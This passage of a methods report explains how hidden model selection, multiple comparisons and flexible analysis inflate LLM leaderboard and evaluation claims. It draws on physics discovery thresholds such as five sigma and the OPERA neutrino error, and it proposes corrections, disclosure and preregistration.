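The correction is simple for someone who knows how many variants a developer tried and how similar they were, but outsiders usually know neither. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden tries a developer could have made without invalidating a published lead.

They consider a developer whose best variant leads a particular rival. Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival. The winner's curse is at its worst when all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate how often luck would produce the observed lead in that case. They split the luck in each variant's lead into a part that all the variants share, G, and a part of its own. The rival's luck belongs to the shared part, because every variant faces the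 same rival. Once G is fixed, the remaining parts are independent, and the same reasoning as in the Šidák formula applies. The probability that at least one of k variants leads by more than m is

1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and m and G are in units of one score's standard error. Averaging this over all the values that G could take gives the global p-value.

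With 27 tries and the usual 5% level, the lead a developer needs depends heavily on how similar the variants are. These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival:

| Assumed correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors of the lead | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Only one try | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
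| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| Any (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

Yang and Chen plot the largest number of tries that a lead survives against the assumed correlation between variants. They apply this to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired public ranking of models that anyone can download, where the top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the public data, they find that this lead would survive 7 tries if the variants correlated at 0.42, 8 at 0.56, 11 at 0.71 and 30 at 0.86. Readers can use the curve without guessing the true number of tries. Someone who thinks the developer tried five variants can accept the lead, while someone who suspects 27 can accept it only if the variants were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.85 or higher.

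The correlation used has to be the lowest between any two variants. A family of near-copies with one odd member has a high average correlation, but the odd member still gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. Public models are only a rough guide to the lowest correlation. Among 12 families on the leaderboard, the least similar pair correlated at 0.565. When Yang and Chen trained their own families of 20 variants, the minimum was between 0.42 and 0.45. Variants trained on preferences between answers were much more alike, with a typical correlation of 0.81. A private family could lie outside these ranges.

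For most of the leaderboard, the number of hidden tries hardly matters. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, and 391 lacked statistical support even assuming each developer had tried only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Of the other three leads, one lost its support if the developer had made as few as three tries, one was large enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 27 tries, and the third was the top model's. These results cover only neighbours in the ranking, and a lead over a model much further down may still have strong support.

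### Why the correlation must match the ranked score

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six equally weighted benchmarks. A benchmark with few questions gives a noisier score than one with many, so it contributes more of the random error in the average. The correlation between variants therefore matters most on small benchmarks.

Yang and Chen showed this with five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The variants' errors correlated at 0.94 on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and at 0.40 on GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. Pooling all the questions gives a correlation of 0.90, because most of them come from MMLU. But GSM8K accounts for 91% of the chance variation in an equally weighted average of the two scores, and on that average the variants correlated at only 0.46. Since the gain from choosing the best variant is proportional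 to √(1 − ρ), using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate it by a factor of about 2.3.

The correlation also depends on what counts as a random draw. The 0.46 treats each question as a separate draw. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the draws, so that a different test might have covered different subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. An auditor should state both the score and the kind of draw, because the same five variants can look very similar or fairly different.

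### Correcting a public leaderboard

The models on a leaderboard also compete with one another, so the top score is inflated even if no developer tested anything in private. Here the competitors' results are public, and analysts can estimate the luck directly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this by repeatedly building smaller leaderboards from the real one. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified as it stood on February 27, 2026, with 173 entries and 500 tasks:

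1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model.
2. Rank the models on those tasks and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score in the draw. The difference estimates how much luck helped it to win.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
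6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The method draws fewer than 500 tasks because equally good models get slightly different scores on the original tasks by chance. In draws of 500, these chance gaps would be about as large as the noise added by drawing, and the method would count some of them as real differences in ability. Smaller draws add enough noise to hide the chance gaps, but draws that are too small also hide real ones.

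Two entries shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Correcting for the number of models and setups tried lowers both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. For each model, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws, then group models whose ranges share a rank. The top group contains 13 of the 173 entries, or 24 with 95% ranges.

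Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks and where 19 of the 81 models were in the top group. Halving the part of the top score that is due to luck takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving the standard error does.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. They did this 200 times for each of the 14 benchmarks. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true ability, the winner's score exceeded its true ability by an average of 1.41 points before correction and 0.21 points after.

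The method can overcorrect when the winner is clearly ahead. In a simulated contest between two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, luck inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. It also corrects only for the models on the leaderboard. If each of the 173 entries were the best of several private variants, luck would inflate the scores further, by an amount these draws cannot measure.

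Anyone who compares every pair of models on a leaderboard is also running many tests. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered 400 questions, and uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference 19% of the time. In the comparison of six real models, five differences were significant before correction, but only three remained so after correcting for all 15 pairs. One of those three was so close to the threshold that it was not significant under an equally defensible statistical model.

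### Prompts, harnesses, subsets and benchmarks

Every choice an evaluator could have made differently is a potential extra try. A developer with three model variants, four prompts, two harnesses and five task subsets has 120 scores to choose from.

Some of these choices can change a score by more than chance does, as Epoch AI found with scaffolds and Parupudi with multiple-choice setups. The harness also affects scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where three of the top seven entries run Claude 4.5 Opus in different harnesses. Two scored 79.2% and the third 76.8%, although their reasoning settings may also have differed. Scores on other tests, such as GPQA-Diamond, vary less.

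Luck can inflate the top score more on a subset of a benchmark, because a subset has fewer tasks. Xu and colleagues' correction for the leader was 0.1 points on all 318 LiveBench tasks, but 1.1 points on the coding tasks alone, 1.9 on the language tasks and 3.9 on instruction following. A developer who reports only its model's best category can therefore benefit both from the larger effect of luck within each category and from having several categories to choose from.

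Developers also decide which benchmarks to report. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected the scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and found scores for only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many scores are surely missing because nobody runs every test on every model, but a reader cannot tell which ones a developer left out because they were disappointing.

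Whoever combines benchmarks into one ranking also makes choices that can affect the result. When Lin and Lin added copies of a benchmark already in an equally weighted ranking, models moved by an average of 1.95 places. Their alternative, which makes similar benchmarks share their weight, reduced the average shift to 0.63 places. Real leaderboards seldom list the same test twice, but including several similar coding tests would also give coding extra influence.

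Like a trials factor in physics, a correction for the number of tries removes only the effect of luck. Most of the range that Parupudi found is not due to luck and would remain however many questions the models answered. A model really does score higher in a harness that suits it. An evaluator can address this by choosing the harness before seeing any scores or by reporting the scores from every harness.

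### Swapping two models' answers

Results from different prompts and subsets overlap in complicated ways, so an evaluator rarely knows how many independent tries they amount to. Physicists solve this problem by running pseudo-experiments on data that contain no signal. An evaluator comparing two models can make such data from the real answers by randomly swapping the model labels, because the labels should not matter if the models are equally good and make similar kinds of errors.

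Suppose that an evaluator wants to claim that model A beats model B, and both have taken the same tasks in every setup.

1. List every score that could have supported the claim, including each combination of prompt, harness and subset.
2. Toss a coin for each task. On heads, swap A's and B's results on that task in all the setups at once.
3. Recalculate A's lead for every combination on the list and record the largest.
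4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Find the share of repeats in which the largest lead is at least as big as the largest lead in the real data. This share is the global p-value.

Statisticians call this a permutation test. It swaps labels at random, as a blind comparison does to hide which model is ahead, but uses the swaps to estimate how large a lead could arise by chance. Swapping a task's results in every setup at once preserves the correlations between setups, so the evaluator does not have to estimate them. The test also takes little computing, because the evaluator does not have to run the models again.

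For example, suppose that a test has ten categories of 50 tasks, and that the models disagree on eight tasks in each category. In the category on databases, A wins seven of the eight, a lead of 12 points. If the evaluator had planned to look only at databases, the p-value would be the chance of at least seven heads in eight tosses, which is 9 in 256, or 3.5%. But if the evaluator looked at all ten categories and reported the most impressive one, the chance of such a lead in at least one of them is

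1 − (247/256)¹⁰ ≈ 30%

The trials factor is between 8 and 9, and the lead is now only weak evidence. Swapping labels would give the same answer without the formula. If the evaluator had instead tried ten prompts on the database tasks, and every prompt had produced the same eight disagreements with the same winners, every swap would give all ten prompts the same lead. The global p-value would then stay at 3.5%, with no correction needed for trying ten prompts. Real prompts fall between these extremes, where no simple formula applies and the swaps are most useful.

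For the test to be valid, the list must include everything the evaluator would have been willing to report. If the evaluator dropped tasks because of the results, the computer has to apply the same rule for dropping tasks after every swap. Both models must also have run in every setup on the list. If A was run with six prompts and B with only one, there is nothing to swap for the other five. When tasks are related, such as questions about the same passage, the evaluator should toss one coin for the whole group. A low p-value shows only that luck is a poor explanation for the largest lead, so A might still be better in one harness and worse in the others.

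If a developer discloses all its variants, the test would have to cover more than two models. Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard operator who has every variant's task-by-task results could redraw the tasks for all the variants together. This also preserves the correlations between variants, and usually allows a less cautious correction than they need when the variants are hidden.

### Which tries count, and what developers should disclose

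Grosso and colleagues' three scopes of "elsewhere" have rough counterparts inside an AI company. The graduate student's scope is one model on one benchmark, with all the prompts, settings and subsets the evaluator tried. The convener's scope is every variant considered for release and every benchmark the announcement could have quoted. The director-general's scope is every score the company has ever calculated, including those of the many unfinished versions it tests automatically during training.

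AI developers have no equivalent of the physicists' five-sigma rule when they announce benchmark scores, so correcting for only the narrowest scope would leave too much uncorrected. Correcting for the widest scope would be excessive, because the evidence for a coding score would then depend on how many translation models the company had tested.

Grosso and colleagues' argument about the Higgs search suggests that a developer should count every try it would have published if that try had scored best. All 27 of Meta's variants count if Meta would have released whichever one got the highest rating. If a company runs 20 benchmarks and announces the three on which it leads, it should count all 20. A run made to find a bug in the harness does not count if nobody would have reported its score. Unfinished versions from training count if the company used their scores to pick the one it released, though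 successive versions are often so similar that they amount to far fewer independent tries.

Developers have one advantage over physicists here, because a company's computers can log every evaluation automatically. For each score that it advertises, a developer could disclose:

- how many variants and setups it scored on that benchmark, and how it chose among them
- whether it settled on the list of candidates before it saw any scores
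- the task-by-task results of every candidate, or at least the lowest correlation between any two
- whether the advertised score comes from the same tasks that it used to choose the winner.

The number of tries is not enough to correct a score, because 27 near-copies are much less likely to produce a lucky high score than 27 very different models. Yang and Chen propose that leaderboards request both the number and a record of how the developer fixed its list of candidates, then publish the curve for each lead. They caution that a declared number does not prove the developer kept to its list. Their calculation also assumes that the developer did not use the benchmark's results to build further variants, which is a separate problem.

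Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Publication would do more than the limit, because luck still raises the score of the best of three equally good variants about 40% as much as it raises the best of 27, and a developer could test one batch of three after another. Arena has not adopted full publication. Its current policy lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately, and does not require them to reveal how many they tried. Scoring the winner on new votes can remove the luck from its score, but readers still do not learn how the other variants did.

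A developer that wants to keep its failures private can choose the winner on one half of the tasks and publish its score on the other half. The number of tries then no longer inflates the published score, as long as nobody uses the second half to choose again. However, the score is less precise because it is based on fewer tasks. On the 500-task test, its standard error would rise from about 2 points to 2.9. The split is worthwhile if the developer tried 27 very different variants, which would otherwise inflate the score by about 4 points, but not if it tried two near-copies. The trade-off is different in safety tests, where lowering a score to allow for luck can hide a dangerous ability.

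## Discovery thresholds in physics and what they protect against

After correcting for the number of places they searched, physicists still have to decide how small a p-value justifies announcing a discovery. Particle physicists usually require five sigma, which corresponds to a p-value of about the chance of guessing 22 coin tosses in a row. According to *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013), journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything weaker. The threshold came from a rough estimate of how many false alarms one field was producing, rather than from statistical theory.

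### Rosenfeld's estimate

In the 1960s, physicists photographed particle tracks in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. They looked for new particles as bumps in histograms of mass, and other groups often failed to confirm the bumps they announced. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, worked out how many bumps chance alone would produce in a year:

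1. Physicists worldwide measured about 2 million events a year. By grouping the outgoing particles in different ways, they calculated about 35 million masses from them.
2. A typical histogram had 2,500 entries, so 35 million masses filled roughly 15,000 histograms.
3. A histogram had about 40 bins, and a bump could start in any of them and be one or more bins wide. Rosenfeld guessed that each histogram offered at least 10 chances of a deceptive bump, or 150,000 a year in total.
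4. Chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries. Physicists should therefore expect four or five of these every year, and about 200 at three sigma.

This corrected for the look-elsewhere effect across a whole field, at a time when nobody could calculate the correction for a single result. Using Rosenfeld's more cautious total of 100,000 potential bumps, Grosso and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a five-sigma bump only about once every 35 years.

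Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. He said experimenters who had spent a year and perhaps a million dollars could publish a weaker bump, but should treat it as a reason to repeat the experiment. The significance of a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the data should raise a real four-sigma signal to about 5.7 sigma, while a chance bump will usually fade.

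The estimate was crude, since the 10 chances per histogram could have been 100. Rosenfeld also warned that an enthusiastic physicist could easily make a two- or three-sigma fluctuation look like four or five sigma by drawing the background curve too low. No threshold can prevent that, which is one reason physicists also need blind analysis.

Physicists did not apply the rule consistently for another quarter of a century. Dorigo (2016) notes in *Extraordinary Claims* that CERN announced the W boson in 1983 from six events, in a paper with no statistical analysis. Theory had predicted the particle's mass, and the physicists had carefully ruled out other explanations. Dorigo considers the top quark the first particle physicists discovered by deliberately applying the five-sigma rule. In 1994 the CDF collaboration described a weaker excess as "evidence". A year later, with three times as much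 data, CDF and its rival DZERO both reached five sigma and claimed discovery. By 2012 the rule was so well established that ATLAS and CMS waited for five sigma to announce the Higgs boson, although both had seen more than three sigma at the same mass six months earlier.

Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, complains that many physicists no longer know where the rule came from. Some apply it to measurements that involved no search.

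### Four reasons for a high threshold

Lyons gives four reasons for the rule. The first is that many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared when physicists collected more data. Lyons adds that someone should check whether five-sigma claims have done better. Dorigo's list of 14 well-known claims offers a partial check. Both three-sigma claims and all four five-sigma claims turned out to be true, while all four four-sigma claims and all four six-sigma claims were false. Dorigo chose the examples to make a point, so they do not show how often such claims fail. But within the list, plausibility was a better guide than the number of sigmas, because all six true claims concerned something that established theory predicted, while the false ones were mostly surprises.

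The look-elsewhere effect, which was Rosenfeld's concern, is another reason, because a high threshold helps to cover the searches that formal corrections leave out.

Lyons also argues that physicists should demand more evidence for less plausible claims. Bayes' theorem shows how much more:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the effect is real than if it is not. If the ratio is 100,000, a physicist who had thought the effect as likely as not should now put the odds at 100,000 to 1 in its favour. A physicist who had put the odds at 10 million to 1 against should still put them at 100 to 1 against. Particle physicists rarely do this calculation formally, but Lyons thinks they reason this way subconsciously and are right to.

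The last reason for a high threshold is systematic error, which is harder to estimate than chance fluctuations. If physicists underestimate it, a high threshold still gives some protection against a false discovery.

Statisticians tend to be sceptical of five sigma because probability formulas seldom describe reality accurately for such rare events. Lyons partly agrees. Particle counts often follow a known formula, so a p-value of 3 in 10 million can be meaningful if chance is the only source of error, but nobody knows the distribution of a systematic error that precisely.

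### Why not the same threshold for every search?

These reasons apply much more strongly to some searches than to others, so Lyons argues against using one threshold for all of them. To start a discussion, Lyons suggested different thresholds for 14 kinds of search, to apply after some correction for the look-elsewhere effect. They include:

| Search | Degree of surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Concern about systematic error | Suggested sigma |
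|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | None | None | 3 |
| Muon g-2 differing from theory | Yes | None | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
| Supersymmetry (a partner for every known particle) | Yes | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | None | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | None | Yes | More than 8 |

The single top quark is the clearest case for a lower threshold. Physicists had already discovered top quarks in pairs and knew their mass, and theory predicted that they would also appear singly. It would have been more surprising not to find them. Even so, CDF and DZERO waited until they had five sigma before claiming a discovery in 2009, 14 years after top quarks were first found in pairs.

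The proposal's weakness is that these numbers are a matter of judgment. Dorigo adapted the table and raised the threshold for muon g-2 from four sigma to five, which makes the required p-value about 110 times smaller. Later events supported Dorigo's caution. *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) reports that the discrepancy had reached about four sigma, but that a new calculation had moved the theoretical prediction closer to the measurement.

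Flexible thresholds could also become another researcher degree of freedom. Physicists with a 4.2-sigma result would be tempted to argue that their search needed only 4 sigma. Dorigo suggests that physicists seek a consensus on the threshold for each important search, which would help if they reached it before seeing the data. Lyons would also consider publishing the p-values without a fixed threshold, since 4.9 sigma and 5.1 sigma are nearly the same evidence. But Lyons doubts that physicists would accept this, because they want a clear answer about whether something is a discovery.

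### Excluding a particle and setting an upper limit

When physicists find no signal, they usually want to say what they have ruled out. They require only 95% confidence for this, so they accept a 5% risk of excluding a real signal. That is about 170,000 times the risk of a false alarm they accept when claiming a discovery.

The thresholds differ because the two mistakes have different consequences. After a false discovery, physicists may reorganise their theories and experiments around a particle that does not exist. After a false exclusion, someone can still find the particle later. *Bayes and Frequentism* (Lyons, 2013) quotes a remark by the physicist Glen Cowan that people who are 95% sure their car keys are not in the kitchen should start looking somewhere else. That is good advice when a mistake only wastes time, but 95% confidence is less reassuring when evaluators are trying to rule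 out a dangerous ability in an AI model.

An experiment can fall short of five sigma without excluding a signal. Lyons uses two p-values to distinguish these cases. One, p₀, is the usual p-value for background alone. The other, p₁, is the probability that background plus a signal of a given size would produce a result at least as low as the one observed. If only p₀ is very small, physicists can claim a discovery. If only p₁ is small, they can exclude a signal of that size. If neither is small, the experiment was not sensitive enough to decide. If both are small, the data fit neither hypothesis.

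An upper limit is the size of the largest signal that the data do not exclude. Suppose physicists search a million decays for a rare kind that their detector catches half the time. They expect no background and see no events. If the true average were three detected events, they would still see none with a probability of e⁻³, or 5%, so they can exclude averages above three with 95% confidence. Since the detector catches only half of these decays, the limit is six per million. They report that the decay happens fewer than six times in a million, not that it never happens. The limit also shows readers how sensitive the search was, because a search of ten times as many decays that also found no events would give a limit ten times lower.

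This method can give absurd results when the background count happens to be low. Suppose physicists expect four background events and see none. Background alone would do that only 1.8% of the time, and adding any signal makes it even less likely. By the 5% rule, they would exclude every possible signal, including ones far too weak for their experiment to detect. To prevent this, physicists at an earlier CERN collider introduced the CLs method, which divides p₁ by the probability that background alone would give a result at least as low. In this example the ratio is e⁻⁽⁴⁺ˢ⁾/e⁻⁴ = e⁻ˢ for a signal that averages s events. It falls below 5% only when s is above three, so the limit is three events again. The CLs method sometimes fails to exclude a signal that the simpler rule would exclude, but it stops physicists from claiming to rule out signals their experiment could not have detected.

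### What happens when the instrument is wrong

A threshold offers limited protection against systematic error. If physicists report a five-sigma effect whose uncertainty is mostly systematic, and the true uncertainty is twice their estimate, the effect is only 2.5 sigma. Its p-value rises from 3 in 10 million to 6 in 1,000, a factor of about 20,000. Lyons passes on a useful check from Cousins, which is to calculate how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and then ask whether an error that large is plausible.

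Large errors are more common than the normal distribution suggests. Dorigo describes a 1975 study of 306 measurements of particle masses and lifetimes, which found too many results far from the accepted values. If the curve that fitted those results held out to five sigma, errors of that size would be more than 1,000 times as common as physicists normally assume. Dorigo cautions against extrapolating that far, but sees the excess as a sign that stated uncertainties can be misleading.

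The OPERA experiment is the best-known example of a fault that the five-sigma threshold did not catch. CERN sent a beam of neutrinos 730 kilometres through the ground to OPERA's detector under Gran Sasso in Italy. In September 2011, OPERA reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a six-sigma effect. Autiero (2011), who presented the result at CERN, described the analysis as blind. The team had spent months looking for a fault without finding one. It did not claim to have overturned relativity, and asked other physicists to examine the measurement.

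Each pulse of neutrinos lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the physicists could not tell exactly when any one neutrino had set out. They had to compare the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos. To rule out a mistake in that step, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long. About 20 neutrinos from these pulses gave the same result. This ruled out a mistake in the comparison, but the new test relied on the same clock.

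The updates to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* report that OPERA disclosed two possible faults in February 2012. A fault in the connector for an optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal to the experiment's main clock could have made the neutrinos seem too fast, and a fault in an oscillator that helped to time the events could have made them seem too slow. In March, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system published *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012). Its seven neutrinos were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because its clock was working. On average, they arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.

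In June, OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso reported neutrino speeds consistent with that of light, and CERN attributed the original result to the faulty fibre-optic timing system. OPERA withdrew its claim. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives an early arrival of only 6.5 nanoseconds, less than its statistical error alone. A 2012 run with better timing equipment gave 0.6 nanoseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), which covers that run, reports with 90% confidence that the neutrinos were at most 2.3 parts per million faster than light and at most 1.8 parts per million slower. OPERA had originally claimed that they were more than 20 parts per million faster.

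Neither blinding nor the threshold could have revealed a bad connector. A 60-nanosecond effect at six sigma implies a total uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, and the corrections moved the result by more than five times that. Lyons's eight-sigma threshold would have blocked the claim, but it was that high only because the claim was so implausible. If OPERA had estimated its uncertainty at 5 nanoseconds, the same fault would have produced a 12-sigma effect and passed even that threshold. The physicists kept looking for a fault because hardly anyone believed the result. If the fault had moved a wrong result towards the speed of light, they might never have found it.

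### When five sigma favours the null hypothesis

A p-value measures how poorly the data fit the null hypothesis, but not whether they fit the alternative any better. Lyons shows the consequences with an experiment that counts events, first in a short run and then in one ten times as long:

| | Short run | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Average count if there is only background | 1 | 10 |
| Average count if the new effect exists | 10 | 100 |
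| Events observed | 10 | 31 |
| Significance against background alone | 5.2 sigma | 5.3 sigma |
| Hypothesis that the data favour | New effect, by about 1.2 million to 1 | Background alone, by about 120 million to 1 |

To get the last row, divide the probability of the observed count under background alone by its probability if the effect exists. Random counts with an average of μ produce exactly n events with a probability of e⁻ᵘμⁿ/n!, where the u in the exponent stands for μ. For averages of μ₀ and μ₁, the ratio is therefore

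(μ₀/μ₁)ⁿ × e^(μ₁ − μ₀)

In the short run this is (1/10)¹⁰ × e⁹, or about 8 in 10 million, which strongly favours the new effect. In the long run it is (1/10)³¹ × e⁹⁰, or about 120 million, which strongly favours background alone. The conclusion reverses even though the significance is nearly the same in both runs. The 10 events in the short run are exactly what the new effect predicts. The 31 events in the long run are far too many for background alone, but the new effect's prediction of 100 fits them even worse.

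The threshold is too strict for the short run, where the data begin to favour the new effect at 4 events (about two sigma), and too lenient for the long run, where they do so only at 40 events (about seven sigma). With 31 events in the long run, p₀ and p₁ are both tiny, so a sensible physicist would suspect that neither hypothesis is right. The effect might be real but weaker than predicted, or the background might be higher than expected.

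This is a simple version of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after the statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley. In the full version, the alternative hypothesis does not specify the size of the effect. Cousins shows that the evidence for the null hypothesis is then proportional to

(τ/σ) × e^(−z²/2)

where z is the significance in sigma, σ is the uncertainty of the measurement, and τ is the range of effect sizes that seemed plausible beforehand. More data make σ smaller. If z stays the same, the evidence therefore shifts towards the null hypothesis.

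Dorigo gives the example of a detector that should record equal numbers of positive and negative particles. Out of a million particles, it records 498,800 positive ones. The p-value for a difference at least this large in either direction is 1.6%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the detector is unbiased. A Bayesian who starts with even odds that the detector is unbiased, and otherwise considers every share of positive particles from 0% to 100% equally likely, concludes that it is 98% likely to be unbiased. But shares such as 10% or 90% were never plausible. If the Bayesian considers only biased shares between 49% and 51%, the probability that the detector is unbiased falls to about 47%. More data does not remove this dependence on which shares seemed plausible at the start, and Cousins finds no consensus among statisticians about how to resolve the paradox.

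Physicists can reduce the problem by reporting the size of an effect and its uncertainty alongside the p-value. Here the positive share is 49.88% ± 0.05 points, so any bias is probably about a tenth of a percentage point. Readers can then decide whether a difference that small matters. Cousins notes that in fundamental physics it often does, because even a tiny departure from theory could signal a new force.

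## Plans and thresholds fixed before an AI evaluation

A discovery threshold gives little protection if researchers can choose the analysis after seeing the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts how psychologists learned this, citing a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Many psychologists have since adopted preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses and analysis before the data exist. Readers can then check whether the researchers kept to the plan. This is a different safeguard from blind analysis, which hides the result from the analyst.

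AI researchers have at least as many choices to make, and trying another one may take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro showed how such choices can change a result by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number just seen. The test was run in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models appeared to show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as evidence that the effect is robust.

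Researchers who use Vaccaro's template to preregister such experiments state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for handling unusable answers, and the statistical test. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Ordinary preregistration is weak in AI evaluation because an evaluator can test a released language model before filing a plan. A psychologist who plans to interview 200 people cannot find out in advance what they will say, but an evaluator can privately try 50 prompts, choose the one that gives the desired result, file a plan containing only that prompt, and then run it again as if for the first time. Although the time stamp would be accurate and the evaluator would have followed the plan exactly, the result would be no more trustworthy than without a plan. Readers have only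 the evaluator's word for how much testing came before the plan.

In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) proposed a remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a low p-value.) Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the whole procedure on existing models.
2. File the plan, with a rule precise enough for an outsider to tell which future models are eligible.
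3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the plan on that model and report the result.

Researchers cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet, so the protocol works if prompts tuned to get a false result from one model tend to fail on the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero, and the team counted an estimate of 3% or more as a false result. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had changed the participants' diets, and the second day was lower about half the time. If a model chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs, its answers would falsely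 support a claim that a diet had worked.

The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations differed in wording, examples, randomness settings and whether the model judged one item at a time or ten. In one configuration with ten reviews at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-written, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two days later, labelled none.

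In the review task, 23 combinations of model and configuration gave a false result, and 17 of these results (73.9%) disappeared on the next model. In the diary task, 32 of 44 disappeared (72.7%). Most of this analysis was retrospective, so the team also followed its own protocol. It filed a plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 97%.

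More than a quarter of the false results still passed, but in the diary task the lenient 53% threshold probably explains much of that. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional 5% test would require 59%. About 24% of all usable configurations in the diary task reached 53%. Configurations that had reached it on one model reached it again on the next model 27% of the time, so choosing a configuration because it worked on the current model helped the researcher very little.

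A more strategic researcher might choose the configuration that had produced the strongest effect so far, or the one that had worked on the most models. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false results under these strategies. It blocked at least 50% when the team considered one company's models at a time, though the numbers were small. Real effects still passed the protocol. When the team built sets of diaries in which the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

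Waiting for a newer model would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the team filed its plan gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search configurations would still have found a false result. A researcher could also file many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Some registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public.

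### From research instruments to models under test

Thomas and colleagues study models as research instruments. A researcher who wants to learn about reviews or diets can use any competent model to take the measurements. An evaluator usually wants to learn about a particular model, and testing its successor will not show whether that model can carry out a cyberattack.

The protocol does carry over to claims about models in general, such as that a style of prompt raises scores or that a training method reduces deception. Researchers can develop such a claim on today's models and test it on the next one. Evaluators who use a model to mark answers could also commit to using the next eligible model as the judge, so that nobody can tune the marking instructions to it. But a failure to transfer is harder to interpret in an evaluation. The diary task had no real effect to find, so any effect that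 appeared was false. If a harness helps one model and not the next, the first result may still be real, because the two models may differ.

Evaluators testing a particular model can follow physicists in fixing the analysis plan before seeing the data. An outside evaluator can file the plan before getting access to the model. A developer can file one before training begins, but this is less convincing because the developer can query unfinished versions throughout training and revise the plan. If the model is already public, the evaluator can file the procedure first and have someone else write the tasks afterwards.

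### Locking the plan with a hash

In 2026, several AI researchers recorded their plans with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash. Researchers who publish the hash before an experiment can later show that they have not altered the plan.

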